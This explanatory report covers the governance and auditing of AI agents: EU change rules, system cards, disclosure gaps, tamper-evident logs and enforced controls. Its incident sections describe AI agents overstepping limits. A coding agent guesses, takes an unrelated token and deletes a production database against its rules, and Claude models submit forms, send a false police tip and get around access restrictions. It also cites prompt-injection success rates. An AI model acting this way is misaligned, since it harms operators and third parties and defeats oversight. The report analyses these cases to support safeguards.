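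Product law also has difficulty with gradual change. The AI Act treats a change as a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues trace the idea to rules written for separate events, such as a software update, whereas an agent's behavior may drift a little with every run.

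According to the paper, choosing from a documented set of tools or learning within one session is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw and tested it. Further training on data from real use may be one. The hardest cases are unplanned changes, such as memory that gradually shifts what an agent does, or a new combination of existing tools.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot lawfully be placed on the EU market if nobody can trace its drift. They published the paper in April 2026, before the amendment postponed the requirements their argument relies on. The conclusion will therefore not apply to new systems before December 2027.

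Supporters of policy reply that change itself can trigger a new review. The paper recommends saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, comparing its behaviour with a baseline from the original assessment, and reassessing it when the difference passes a threshold. The furniture company could use triggers like these:

| Change | How the company notices | What it does |
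|---|---|---|
| New model | The maker's notice, or the model's name in the trace | Reruns the approval tests before switching |
| New tool or connection | A request to the IT department | Reviews the access before granting it |
| Edited instructions | The version history | Has the owner approve the edit |
| New memories or supplier data | A shift in the agent's orders | Investigates when the shift passes a threshold |

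This works fairly well for models, tools and instructions, because somebody changes them at a particular moment. Memory and data can change on every run, and the company may see only the effect. Say that vendor 417 received 30% of orders during the approval tests and receives 36% of the next 100. If the agent's underlying habits have not changed, the share will still typically vary by about

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

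A rise of six points could therefore easily be chance. A rise to 48% would be almost four times the typical variation and worth investigating, although vendor 417 may simply have cut its prices. An agent that places ten orders a month would take ten months to place the 100 orders.

A low threshold would also send the same agent back to its reviewers so often that they may start approving it without reading, as programmers do with permission prompts. A small company may find it cheaper to prevent some changes than to detect them. For instance, it could clear the agent's memory after each order and keep supplier preferences in a file that only the head of purchasing can edit.

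### The state of the running agent

Even a current policy describes how the agent should work, so it doesn't show any differences in the running system. The furniture company's rule could set a $5,000 limit while the ordering system accepts orders of up to $50,000, because an administrator raised the limit for a test on Tuesday and forgot to restore it. The head of purchasing could have the training and authority that Article 26 requires but be on holiday with no deputy.

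Record-keeping has the same gap. IAPP says most mid-sized companies have rules on how long to keep data, but often lack proof that the rules cover their AI systems and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs. Nannini and colleagues similarly read Article 14 as requiring oversight that works while the system is in use, so a provider would need records of the decisions people actually made. If the supplier disputed the hinge order, the company could produce its $5,000 rule at once, but it would need the ordering system's settings history to show which limit applied that morning.

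## Documentation and audit

The supplier in that dispute can't look up the limit in the furniture company's ordering system, and neither can a warehouse applicant, an insurer or a regulator deciding whether to investigate. The main argument for documentation is that people outside the company can judge its agent only by what someone has written down and will show them.

### What documents are for

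Supporters of documentation intend it for buyers as well as regulators. A company choosing between two purchasing agents can use it to compare them before running either. If the maker wrote that its agent asks before every payment, and the agent paid a supplier without asking, the customer can cite the written claim. Writing the documentation also helps the operator, because whoever fills in a line headed "accounts the agent can use" has to find out which accounts those are.

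The best-known documents are system cards, which developers publish alongside new models. They grew out of model cards, the much shorter standard descriptions of trained models that researchers proposed in 2019. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the model's training, its behaviour in safety tests, its resistance to hidden instructions and the safeguards around it.

### Describing the model and missing the agent

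Even an accurate system card for a model can leave out most of what the furniture company needs to know. The card describes the model's skill but not the agent's access, because the operator chooses the agent's tools and credentials, usually after the developer has published the card.

Anthropic (2026) summarises its system cards on a public website, the Transparency Hub. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, Anthropic reports that an attacker who hides instructions in outside content has a 0.2% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts in coding tasks, 4.0% when the model uses tools and 24.4% when it operates a computer through the screen.

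Suppose the purchasing agent runs on this model and calls the ordering system directly. A new supplier takes orders only through its website, so an administrator gives the agent a browser that it operates through the screen. If the test figures applied here, the agent would become about six times as easy to hijack, even though its model and the model's card had not changed.

Most of these tests also leave out the protections in finished products. Anthropic generally measures the model on its own, and OpenAI runs its main safety tests without system-level safeguards. The developer's own product may be safer than the card indicates, but an operator that builds its own harness can't assume it gets the same protections. Model names can also mislead readers, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released with two levels of safeguards.

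A card about the agent itself is more informative. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists the agent's browser, terminal with limited network access, and connections to outside sources such as Google Drive. In September 2026 OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra model's card. The appendix covers dots, a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. Each dot has its own cloud computer, follows up by email and Slack, and often passes work to other agents.

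For the appendix, OpenAI tested the model inside the dots harness, with the rules that tell a dot when to ask its user. One test gave the agent a chain of tasks in the same environment and often changed what it was allowed to do between tasks without announcing the change. OpenAI flagged 8.6% of samples for moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and 19.7% when there were ten. It found no severe violations. Testing the bare model on one task at a time could not have revealed this pattern.

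However, OpenAI can't list the credentials that the furniture company gives its agent, so only the company can document them. A useful file would list the exact model and harness, the current instructions, every tool and its permissions, the network addresses the agent can reach, what information it keeps between orders, who approves its actions and who owns it. The owner's name should match the one in the agent registry. The file would still miss any access its author didn't know about, such as the key in the old script.

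Documents also go out of date, even those from well-staffed developers. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in its first month, once to correct health test results that a misconfiguration had distorted. An operator can have software generate part of the file from the running system's settings. That would keep the list of tools current, but someone would still have to write down what the agent is for.

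### What developers disclose

Few developers publish documents specifically about their agents. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first public database of deployed agents, found plenty of information about what the agents could do but little about their safety. The most recent edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, examines fewer agents in more depth and uses new selection criteria, so its counts are hard to compare with the earlier ones.

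The researchers began with 95 candidate agents and kept 30. Each had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change things outside the conversation and handle varied tasks. It also had to be available to the public, usable without programming skills, and either popular or made by a large or prominent developer. Twelve of the 30 are chat assistants with tools, thirteen are platforms for automating business work, and five operate a browser or device.

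The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, using only information that was public on December 31, 2025. They didn't test how the agents behaved. At least one other researcher reviewed every entry, and the developers had four weeks to send corrections. Only 23% replied, and four gave substantive comments.

Across the whole index, 17% of the fields were empty. Of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 (56%) were empty.

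| What the researchers found in public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way for the user to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A reference to a general AI safety framework | 15 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A sandbox or other isolation | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card about the agent itself | 4 |
| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |

The four agents with their own cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Only Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in one. Business platforms had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety fields empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants.

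An empty field means that the researchers found no public information. The developer may have run tests and kept the results private, or shown them to large customers under a confidentiality agreement. The sample also leaves out specialised agents, such as those sold only for purchasing, and some developers have published more since the cutoff. Still, the gap between the safety fields and the rest is hard to explain as an accident, because the same companies described their products in detail elsewhere.

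*The 2025 AI Agent Index* warns that regulators and buyers may get "false assurance" from documents that cover only the model. It also suggests that voluntary reporting is not enough and that governments may need to require it. Its counts show that most developers disclose little when they don't have to, but not whether mandatory reporting would produce useful information or just completed forms.

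### Management-system records

Business products more often come with certificates. Only five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standard, such as one for information security. HubSpot lists several certifications for its Breeze agents and reports that a security firm tried to break in, but the researchers found no description of the methods or results.

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard written for AI, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation manages its use of AI. ISO (2023), the international standards body, describes it as the first of its kind and intends it for organisations that provide or use AI. According to iTeh's summary, *Information technology*, the standard's main topics include an AI policy, risk assessment and treatment, assessment of the system's impact, staff competence, documented information and control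 of daily operation.

The furniture company could apply the standard to its purchasing agent. The company would decide that the agent falls within the management system's scope, assess what could go wrong and whom that would affect, choose controls, and keep records of these decisions. It would then audit itself and have its managers review the results. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* the standard notes that an organisation can stop there or seek an outside assessment, and that the standard doesn't cover certification. ISO (2025) has since published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that issue the certificates.

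The supplier would learn from a certificate that the company has a procedure for reviewing its agents' access and that an outside assessor has examined it, but not that an administrator had raised the order limit to $50,000 on Tuesday. The supplier would also have to buy the standard, which costs 225 Swiss francs, to find out exactly what the certificate covers.

A file or certificate can't stop an order, and whoever writes the file usually has an interest in how the agent looks. To check the file, an outsider needs evidence from the running system that the writer can't change afterwards.

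### What makes an agent auditable

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing in *Auditable Agents*. Accountability means that an auditor can determine whether the agent broke a rule and who was responsible. Auditability means that the system keeps enough trustworthy evidence to determine this, and auditing means examining that evidence. They argue that an agent system must be auditable to be accountable, so designers have to plan for audits from the start.

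They divide auditability into five dimensions. The examples here apply them to the purchasing agent.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | How the purchasing agent could fail | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows an order but not the quantity | The share of relevant actions in the log, and the share of necessary details kept for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits two refused attempts before the order went through | The share of phases in the log, such as retries and approvals, and how much is missing |
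| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | The log has no field for who approved the order | The share of rules that the log can settle |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log shows a freight agent's booking but not the buyer behind it | The share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | An administrator can edit the log | The protection on the log: none, append-only, hash-chained or signed |

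A log can have high coverage but low fidelity. Suppose an agent takes 200 relevant actions and the log records 190 of them, so its coverage is 95%. If an auditor needs five details about each action and the log keeps only two, its fidelity is 40%, and the auditor can reconstruct very little.

Policy checkability is the most useful of the five for an operator who is still designing a log. If a rule requires the head of purchasing to approve any order above $5,000 before it goes out, an auditor needs to know the amount, the approver and the times of the approval and the order. Without a field for the approver, the auditor can't tell whether a $7,600 order complied, and more entries in the same format wouldn't help. Nian and colleagues give such cases their own verdict, "undecidable", alongside "comply" and "violate".

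A company can avoid gaps in its log by writing the rules first and deriving the log's fields from them. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) describes a similar gap, noting that logs may show calls without recording which authority permitted them. A company that just logs whatever the software produces will probably discover such gaps during its first dispute.

All of this works only for rules a machine can check. Whether an email contained information that could identify a customer is often a matter of judgement, and Nian and colleagues leave such rules for later research. They also don't say how high an agent should score on each measure, which depends on what the agent does and which laws apply to it.

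### The measurements

Nian and colleagues support their argument with tests of three tools, all of which members of the group built themselves.

One scanner checks an agent's code before deployment. In six well-known open-source projects, it reported 617 security findings and rated 269 critical. Almost two-thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The paper treats these flaws as a sign that the projects would also do badly in an audit, because a system with insecure tools is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That inference is loose, since a project could have a dangerous tool and still keep an excellent log of its use.

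The count of 617 findings may also be too high. When the researchers ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of those concerned privileges that OpenClaw grants to extensions on purpose, so the share of false positives could be lower in other software. Even so, the 617 findings are better treated as leads to check than as confirmed flaws.

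The most persuasive results come from Aegis, a tool that checks each call before it runs and writes a protected record of the decision. The check added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and less than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so nobody would notice the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 prepared attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records identified what made each call, but only part of the chain of delegation behind it.

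The last tool is for cases where the log is missing. It places a faint statistical pattern in each agent's text, which an auditor with the right key can use to work out which agent wrote which passage. In the main tests, it assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. With every agent identifier removed, agent-level attribution was only about 22% to 24%, compared with 4% at best for the other methods tested. The pattern can't show whether an agent followed a rule, so it is a poor replacement for a log.

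The study did not include a complete audit of any deployed agent, from the first record to a verdict, and none of the projects was a commercial product. The results make it plausible that operators could build auditable agents at modest cost, but they don't show that auditors with such records reach the right verdict more often.

### Replies to two rival views

Nian and colleagues argue that monitoring software can display every run without providing all of this, though some engineers would consider it enough. A dashboard may show prompts and tool names but omit approvals and the caller's identity, and lack protection against editing. The operator can see from it that something happened, but an auditor also has to know whether the action complied and who was responsible. This is a fair criticism of many current products, but a weaker one of observability as an idea, since a company could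 add the missing fields to its traces and protect them.

Others think that blocking a bad action matters more than explaining it later. An article published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, makes this case. Its author had previously argued for better audit trails and still wants them, but now considers them insufficient. If an assistant shows an employee a document he isn't cleared to see, even a perfect record of the mistake can't undo it. The author therefore argues that the system should be able to allow, restrict, escalate or stop each action as it happens.

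Nian and colleagues accept that blocking matters a great deal, but answer that someone still has to explain a blocked action, trace an allowed one, and find out who overrode the system and why. Aegis also records each decision as it makes it, so a company that installs such a check gets much of the audit evidence with it. Their reply shows that companies still need audits when they block actions, but not that a company that can afford only one should choose the audit.

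The paper proposes an Auditability Card to help outsiders see what they could check. The one-page form has a question for each dimension and another about what happens when logs are missing. The answers for Aegis include "No built-in recovery", which is more informative than most of what the index's researchers found.

### How a hash chain protects a log

In an ordinary database table, an administrator can change the quantity on an old order and leave no sign of it. A hash chain makes such a change detectable.

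A hash function *H* turns any text into a string of fixed length, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody can in practice find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, each hash depends on the new entry and on the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value.

A toy function is small enough to work by hand. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the quantity ordered, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. Starting from 1, three orders for 20,000, 500 and 1,200 screws give:

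- *h*₁: 7 × 1 + 20,000 = 20,007, remainder 25
- *h*₂: 7 × 25 + 500 = 675, remainder 93
- *h*₃: 7 × 93 + 1,200 = 1,851, remainder 8

Suppose someone later changes the first order to 2,000. The hashes become 67, 96 and 29. An auditor who wrote down the final hash, 8, on the day of the third order recalculates the chain, gets 29 and knows that someone has changed the log. The toy function has only 97 possible hashes, so some changes would go undetected by chance. Aegis uses SHA-256, a standard function with 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes.

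The auditor has to keep the log's latest hash somewhere the administrator can't reach. Otherwise the administrator could alter the log, recalculate every later hash and present a chain that looks intact. The company could email the latest hash to its auditor every evening, or sign each entry with a key that the administrator can't use. Signing an old log is less useful because, as Nian and colleagues point out, a signature added in June can't show whether the March entries were changed before then.

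| What someone does | Does the chain reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Changes, deletes or reorders old entries | Yes, if the later hashes stay as they were |
| Changes an old entry and recalculates every later hash | Only if an outsider holds a hash from after that entry |
| Cuts off the most recent entries | Only if an outsider holds a hash from the missing part |
| Records 2,000 when the agent ordered 20,000 | No |
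| Places an order that never reaches the log | No |

The chain protects whatever the software wrote, even if it was false or incomplete. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that a log without an approval step could mean either that nobody approved the order or that nobody recorded the approval. They suggest that the software could mark the start and end of each phase. An approval that started but never ended would then stand out, but an agent that bypassed the logging software would leave no marks.

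An auditor can find orders that were never logged by comparing the log with the ordering system's records, as they would do with a trace. The auditor could also use the supplier's invoices, which the company can't edit.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Even when records are complete and intact, someone has to examine them. Software can check a rule such as the $5,000 approval on every run. A person has to judge whether the agent chose a sensible supplier, and can usually read only a sample of the records.

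Suppose that an auditor picks 300 runs at random and finds no failures. If the agent fails on a share *p* of its runs, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean sample 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass this audit about once in twenty tries. For an operator with 10,000 runs a day, that rate means about 100 failures a day. The true failure rate of an agent that passes may be much lower, or zero.

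The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean runs. At 10,000 runs a day, an auditor would need about 30,000 clean runs to rule out more than one failure a day, which is every run the agent makes in three days. The furniture company's agent places too few orders for this kind of test. At ten orders a month, it takes two and a half years to place 300, and the product's maker will have replaced the model long before then, so the early orders will be evidence about a different agent.

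The average can also hide the cases that matter most. If 2% of runs involve orders above $5,000, a random sample of 300 contains about six of them. Even if all six are clean, the failure rate for large orders could be as high as 39%. The auditor should probably sample more large orders, but would then have to report on them separately, because the mixed sample would no longer represent the agent's ordinary work.

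Developers' tests have the same limits. OpenAI ran 100 trials in which a dot received 500 emails, 166 of them attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded. If the trials were independent, the failure rate could still be up to about 3% per trial. In another test, an automated attacker made 2,638 attempts and also failed every time. If those attempts were independent, the upper limit would be about 0.1% per attempt, but they came in 100 chains, and within each chain the attacker kept refining one email. The real limit is probably between the two figures, and it applies only to attacks like the ones OpenAI tried. OpenAI makes the general point in the card's change log that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability.

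The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. An auditor who notices only four in five failures has to raise the limit from 1% to about 1.25%. If the auditor can't recognise some kind of failure, clean runs give no evidence about how often it occurs, however many there are.

An auditor who checks runs against the company's rules can't object to a bad rule. The order of hinges for a discontinued cabinet broke no rule, so with every field filled in and every hash correct, the auditor would count it among the 300 clean runs.

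## Are written rules enough, or must limits be enforced?

A company's rule affects an order only if the agent follows it or other software enforces it. The furniture company could put its $5,000 limit in the purchasing agent's instructions, the ordering system, or both.

Engineers who favour enforcement regard an instruction to a model as a request, because the model usually follows it but doesn't have to. The model may make an exception to a spending limit for an urgent $40,000 order, whereas an ordering system that enforces the limit would block the order unless someone had programmed an exception.

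Critics answer that software can enforce a rule only if someone has stated it exactly and the software can check it before the agent acts. The ordering system can compare a price with $5,000, but it can't check whether the company treats its suppliers fairly. Koch (2026) makes this argument in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, using a procurement agent much like the furniture company's, but would still put the spending limit into software. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how many of a company's other rules can be stated and checked as exactly as a spending limit.

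### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one its customers used. Jer Crane, the company's founder, published an account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab later gave the side of Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

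The agent was Cursor, a coding product, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. When a credential there didn't match, the agent decided, without asking anyone, to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files.

The agent needed a token for this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deleting volumes. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, which accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held production data. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

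The backups also appeared to be gone, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Written rules were in force throughout. The agent later quoted one against running destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly asks for them. An agent's "confession" is weak evidence of why it acted, but Crane confirms that the rules this agent quoted match Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own.

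Read literally, the ban on destructive git commands didn't cover what the agent did, because git is a tool for tracking versions of code and the agent deleted a volume through Railway's interface. Any programmer would see that the ban's purpose also extends to wiping a production database. The agent also quoted an emphatic instruction never to guess, and by its own account it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The deletion was therefore partly disobedience and partly a gap in the wording. A model that follows instructions more reliably would help with the disobedience, but someone has to notice a gap, or the model has to apply the rule's purpose to a case its author left out.

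Software limits existed, but none stopped this request. Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop destructive commands. Railway's web dashboard held every volume deletion for 48 hours so that a customer could cancel it, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Enforcement can also be faulty. Crane reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting meant to keep agents from changing anything until the user approves.

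### Where the founder's and Railway's accounts differ

| | Crane, the day after | Railway, within days |
|---|---|---|
| Token scopes | Nobody can limit a token by operation, environment or resource | A token can cover an account, a workspace or a project, down to one environment |
| Backups | Railway keeps them in the same volume as the data, so they vanished with it | Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site |
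| Recovery | PocketOS is running on a three-month-old copy | Railway has recovered the database with all its data |
| Main fault | Railway's design and Cursor's failed safeguards | An older interface without the dashboard's delay, and a token with too much access |

Each account is partly right about the tokens. Abdelwahab says that PocketOS's token had access to the whole account, the broadest scope Railway offered, and that narrower ones were available. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the right scope obvious, and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the work required. But none of the account, workspace and project tokens on Railway's list is limited to particular operations. A token confined to the production environment would have been enough to manage the live domains but, going by that list, could still have deleted the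 production volume. Railway offers finer permissions through OAuth, but it designed that route for outside apps that act for a user.

Crane's and Abdelwahab's accounts of the backups differ mostly because of timing. When Crane wrote, more than 30 hours had passed and Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. Crane quoted a warning in Railway's own documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab doesn't dispute the quotation, and explains that the deletion also removed the backups from the customer's screen while copies survived elsewhere. PocketOS got its data back, but it had no way of knowing it would, and its customers had already lost a Saturday.

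Railway changed the interface that week. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288*, a volume deleted through the interface now stays recoverable for 48 hours, as it already did in the dashboard. Railway also delays deleting the backups. Crane had asked instead for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Many companies run scripts that delete old volumes automatically, and a confirmation would halt them all, while a delay lets them keep running. The delay also doesn't require Railway to judge who sent the request or why.

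Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's newer connection, which has short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent can't go rogue there. This agent instead found a token on disk and called the older interface directly, so the newer connection would have protected PocketOS only if Railway had closed or limited the older one.

The deletion is good evidence that written rules can fail when a lot depends on them, but it is little evidence of how often they fail. Nobody has counted how often a Cursor agent hit a credential error, followed its instructions and asked before acting.

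### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A less serious failure three months later shows more about how written rules go wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes what Claude models did on live websites during tests and staff use. Anthropic sorts the cases into four groups: running commands on someone else's server, submitting sensitive forms, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in Anthropic's own web-fetching tool. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September.

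The form submissions are the most directly relevant to written rules, and Search Engine Journal describes three kinds. In one, an unreleased research model was working with a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model accidentally closed it, and the model submitted the real form.

In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several times because it wrongly predicted that one more confirmation page would follow. The rule clearly covered this action, and the model broke it despite reading it correctly. A block on submissions outside the model would have worked regardless of what the model predicted.

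The false police tip came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, but the page did not describe a suspect. It left the optional name and contact fields blank and sent the form.

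| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 18, 11:27 p.m. | Claude submits the tip |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers it and ends the test |
| October 7 | Anthropic notifies the police, by the police's account |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report |

Discovery took 72 days and notification another nine. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), a Japanese trade report, dates the notification to October 8, after Anthropic had finished a technical review. The police website had marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

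The instructions for this test told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic as saying the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Whoever wrote them was probably thinking of deleted records when banning destructive submissions, though a false witness statement in a murder case is arguably destructive too. The model treated the form as one more example task. Search Engine Journal reports that, on Anthropic's reading of the transcript, Claude seemed to be producing sample content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

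Enforcing the same list of bans in software would not have stopped the tip, because the list didn't cover submitting a form. A system that refuses any action it has no rule for, like the one Oswal and Cadeddu describe, would have stopped it. But a search box is also a form, and a test agent that can't submit forms can do little on the web. Someone would have to decide which forms to allow, one by one or at least site by site.

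In this case, it mattered more whether the rule listed what the agent may do or what it may not do. A written instruction can also use the stricter approach of listing only what is allowed. "Read pages and use search boxes, and send nothing else to any site" would have covered the tip form, though a model could still misread a page, as Haiku 4.5 did when it wrongly predicted another confirmation.

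Anthropic responded mostly with enforcement. It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards catch such behaviour. It also built measures to detect and block the behaviour, which stopped every reported case in its tests. The designers already knew about those cases, so the result is weaker evidence that the measures would stop an unforeseen one. Anthropic is also changing its training, but according to ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, it acknowledges that training alone may not be enough.

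In the other groups of cases, enforcement wasn't enough. The models found a way past technical restrictions, including tokens or fees that protected data and limits built into Anthropic's fetching tool. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, much as the PocketOS deletion began with a credential that didn't work. An operator who blocks an action should therefore expect the agent to try something else, and should check what else it can reach.

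### Turning a policy into a software check

Koch offers a method for deciding which rules belong in software. The criteria include whether the harm has to be stopped before it happens, whether the software can observe everything the rule depends on, and whether the rule is precise or calls for social or ethical judgement. Koch also considers how hard a mistake is to undo and whether the result leaves clear evidence, and applies the method to a company whose agent compares quotes and drafts purchase orders.

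| Requirement | How enforceable before the action | Where Koch puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors receive orders | High | A restricted vendor directory and a check of the vendor's number |
| A person approves purchases above €5,000 | High | An approval step that the amount triggers |
| The agent reaches only the systems it needs | High to medium | Narrow credentials and a check on each tool |
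| Every change is traceable and repeatable | Medium to high | Logging during the run, with review afterwards |
| Supplier ranking is fair, explainable and open to challenge | Low | The design of the ranking, regular audits, and people for the exceptions |

To turn a rule into a check, Koch rewrites it as seven parts:

κ = ⟨*a*, *x*, *r*, φ, δ, ε, *o*⟩

Here *a* is who acts, *x* the kind of action, *r* what the action affects, φ the condition that must hold, δ the decision that follows, ε the evidence the check leaves and *o* the owner. The vendor rule easily fills all seven places. Writing the ranking rule in the same form shows where it fails.

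| Part | Approved vendors | Fair ranking |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, the actor | The purchasing agent | The purchasing agent |
| *x*, the action | Create a purchase order | Rank the quotes |
| *r*, what it affects | A vendor's record | Each supplier's chance of an order |
| φ, the condition | The vendor is on the approved list | The ranking is fair |
| δ, the decision | Allow or deny | Unclear, since nothing can test φ |
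| ε, the evidence | A signed record of the decision | An audit report every few months |
| *o*, the owner | The purchasing department | The purchasing department |

The company could fill the gap with a measurable rule that software can enforce perfectly, such as a ban on giving any vendor more than 40% of orders. But the rule would turn away the cheapest vendor after a price cut, and it would permit a ranking that always puts new suppliers last. Koch warns against replacing a broad requirement with a misleading rule of thumb, and wants companies to test for this. Under the 40% rule, the log would show no violations, and the company might take that as proof of fairness.

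Some rules look unenforceable only because the software lacks a piece of information. A reviewer who has never seen the catalogue needs judgement to apply the rule "Don't order parts for discontinued products." If the company connects its product list to the ordering system, the software can look up each product and block orders for discontinued ones. Engineers can fairly say that critics underestimate how many rules are like this. A rule requiring fairness to suppliers is harder to enforce, because even with more data, someone has to decide how much a new supplier's lack of a record should count against it.

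Claude Duet, an agent that Anthropic offers in a research preview, uses both enforced limits and written rules. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) reports that users type their passwords into a form that sends them straight to the agent's browser, so the model never receives them. Anthropic instructs Duet never to share card or identity numbers, even when asked. A separate classifier scans outgoing messages for sensitive information, though Anthropic acknowledges that it may miss some and may flag harmless messages. Engineers can route passwords around the model because they enter at one known point, but details about a user's health can appear anywhere in an email, so Anthropic has to rely on an instruction and an imperfect check to protect them.

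Koch's method is a way to reason about a design, and Koch has not tried it on a deployed agent. The rules in the worked case are also easy to classify. A real company would find many that are harder to classify, such as "don't pay much more than the usual price". It can set a figure for "much more" and accept that the figure will sometimes be wrong.

### Approvals that outlive their facts

Even an exact rule can go wrong if the facts change between the approval and the action. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. The agent approves a claim at $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, and a system that checks only for an approval will still pay the claim.

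Checking the amount again just before payment would catch this, but not every such case. Suppose the head of purchasing approves the $7,600 hinge order at 10:00, and the order waits in the outbox until 11:00. At 10:20 a customer cancels half the cabinets the hinges were for. At 11:00 the vendor is still approved, the amount is unchanged and the approval matches the order exactly, so the order goes out.

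Bhadane and colleagues separate the approval, which is a recorded decision, from an "allowance", which is the system's current permission to act on it. The process works like this:

1. When someone approves an action, the system stores every input behind the decision, such as the amount, the evidence, the approver's authority and the version of the policy.
2. New events go into a log that nobody can edit.
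3. If an event changes one of the stored inputs, the system cancels the allowance and decides again.
4. Immediately before the action, the software that holds the credentials checks that the allowance is still current. No new event may enter the log between this check and the action.

If the estimate later falls back to $4,800, the old allowance stays cancelled, because the log still contains the change. The hinge order would return to the head of purchasing at 10:20 if someone had listed the customer's cabinet order among the inputs.

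Bhadane and colleagues tested the design on 42 cases that they wrote themselves, 27 with a failure and 15 without. They used scripted proposals instead of a live agent, and compared their system with one that evaluates each action only once.

| Result | Judges once | Checks again after changes |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated approvals noticed, out of 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Harmful effects, out of 23 actions that should not have gone ahead | 15 | 1 |
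| Proposals sent to a person, out of 43 | 5 | 14 |
| Harmless cases held needlessly, out of 15 | 0 | 1 |

The one remaining harmful effect came from an action that was valid when it left the system. The facts changed before the outside party completed it, so the company had to compensate for it.

These results show little more than that the design works as intended. The simpler system could not have noticed an outdated approval, because it was built without a step to recheck approvals. The paper acknowledges that an ordinary check of current policy just before each action would detect many of the same changes, but it doesn't compare the design with such a check.

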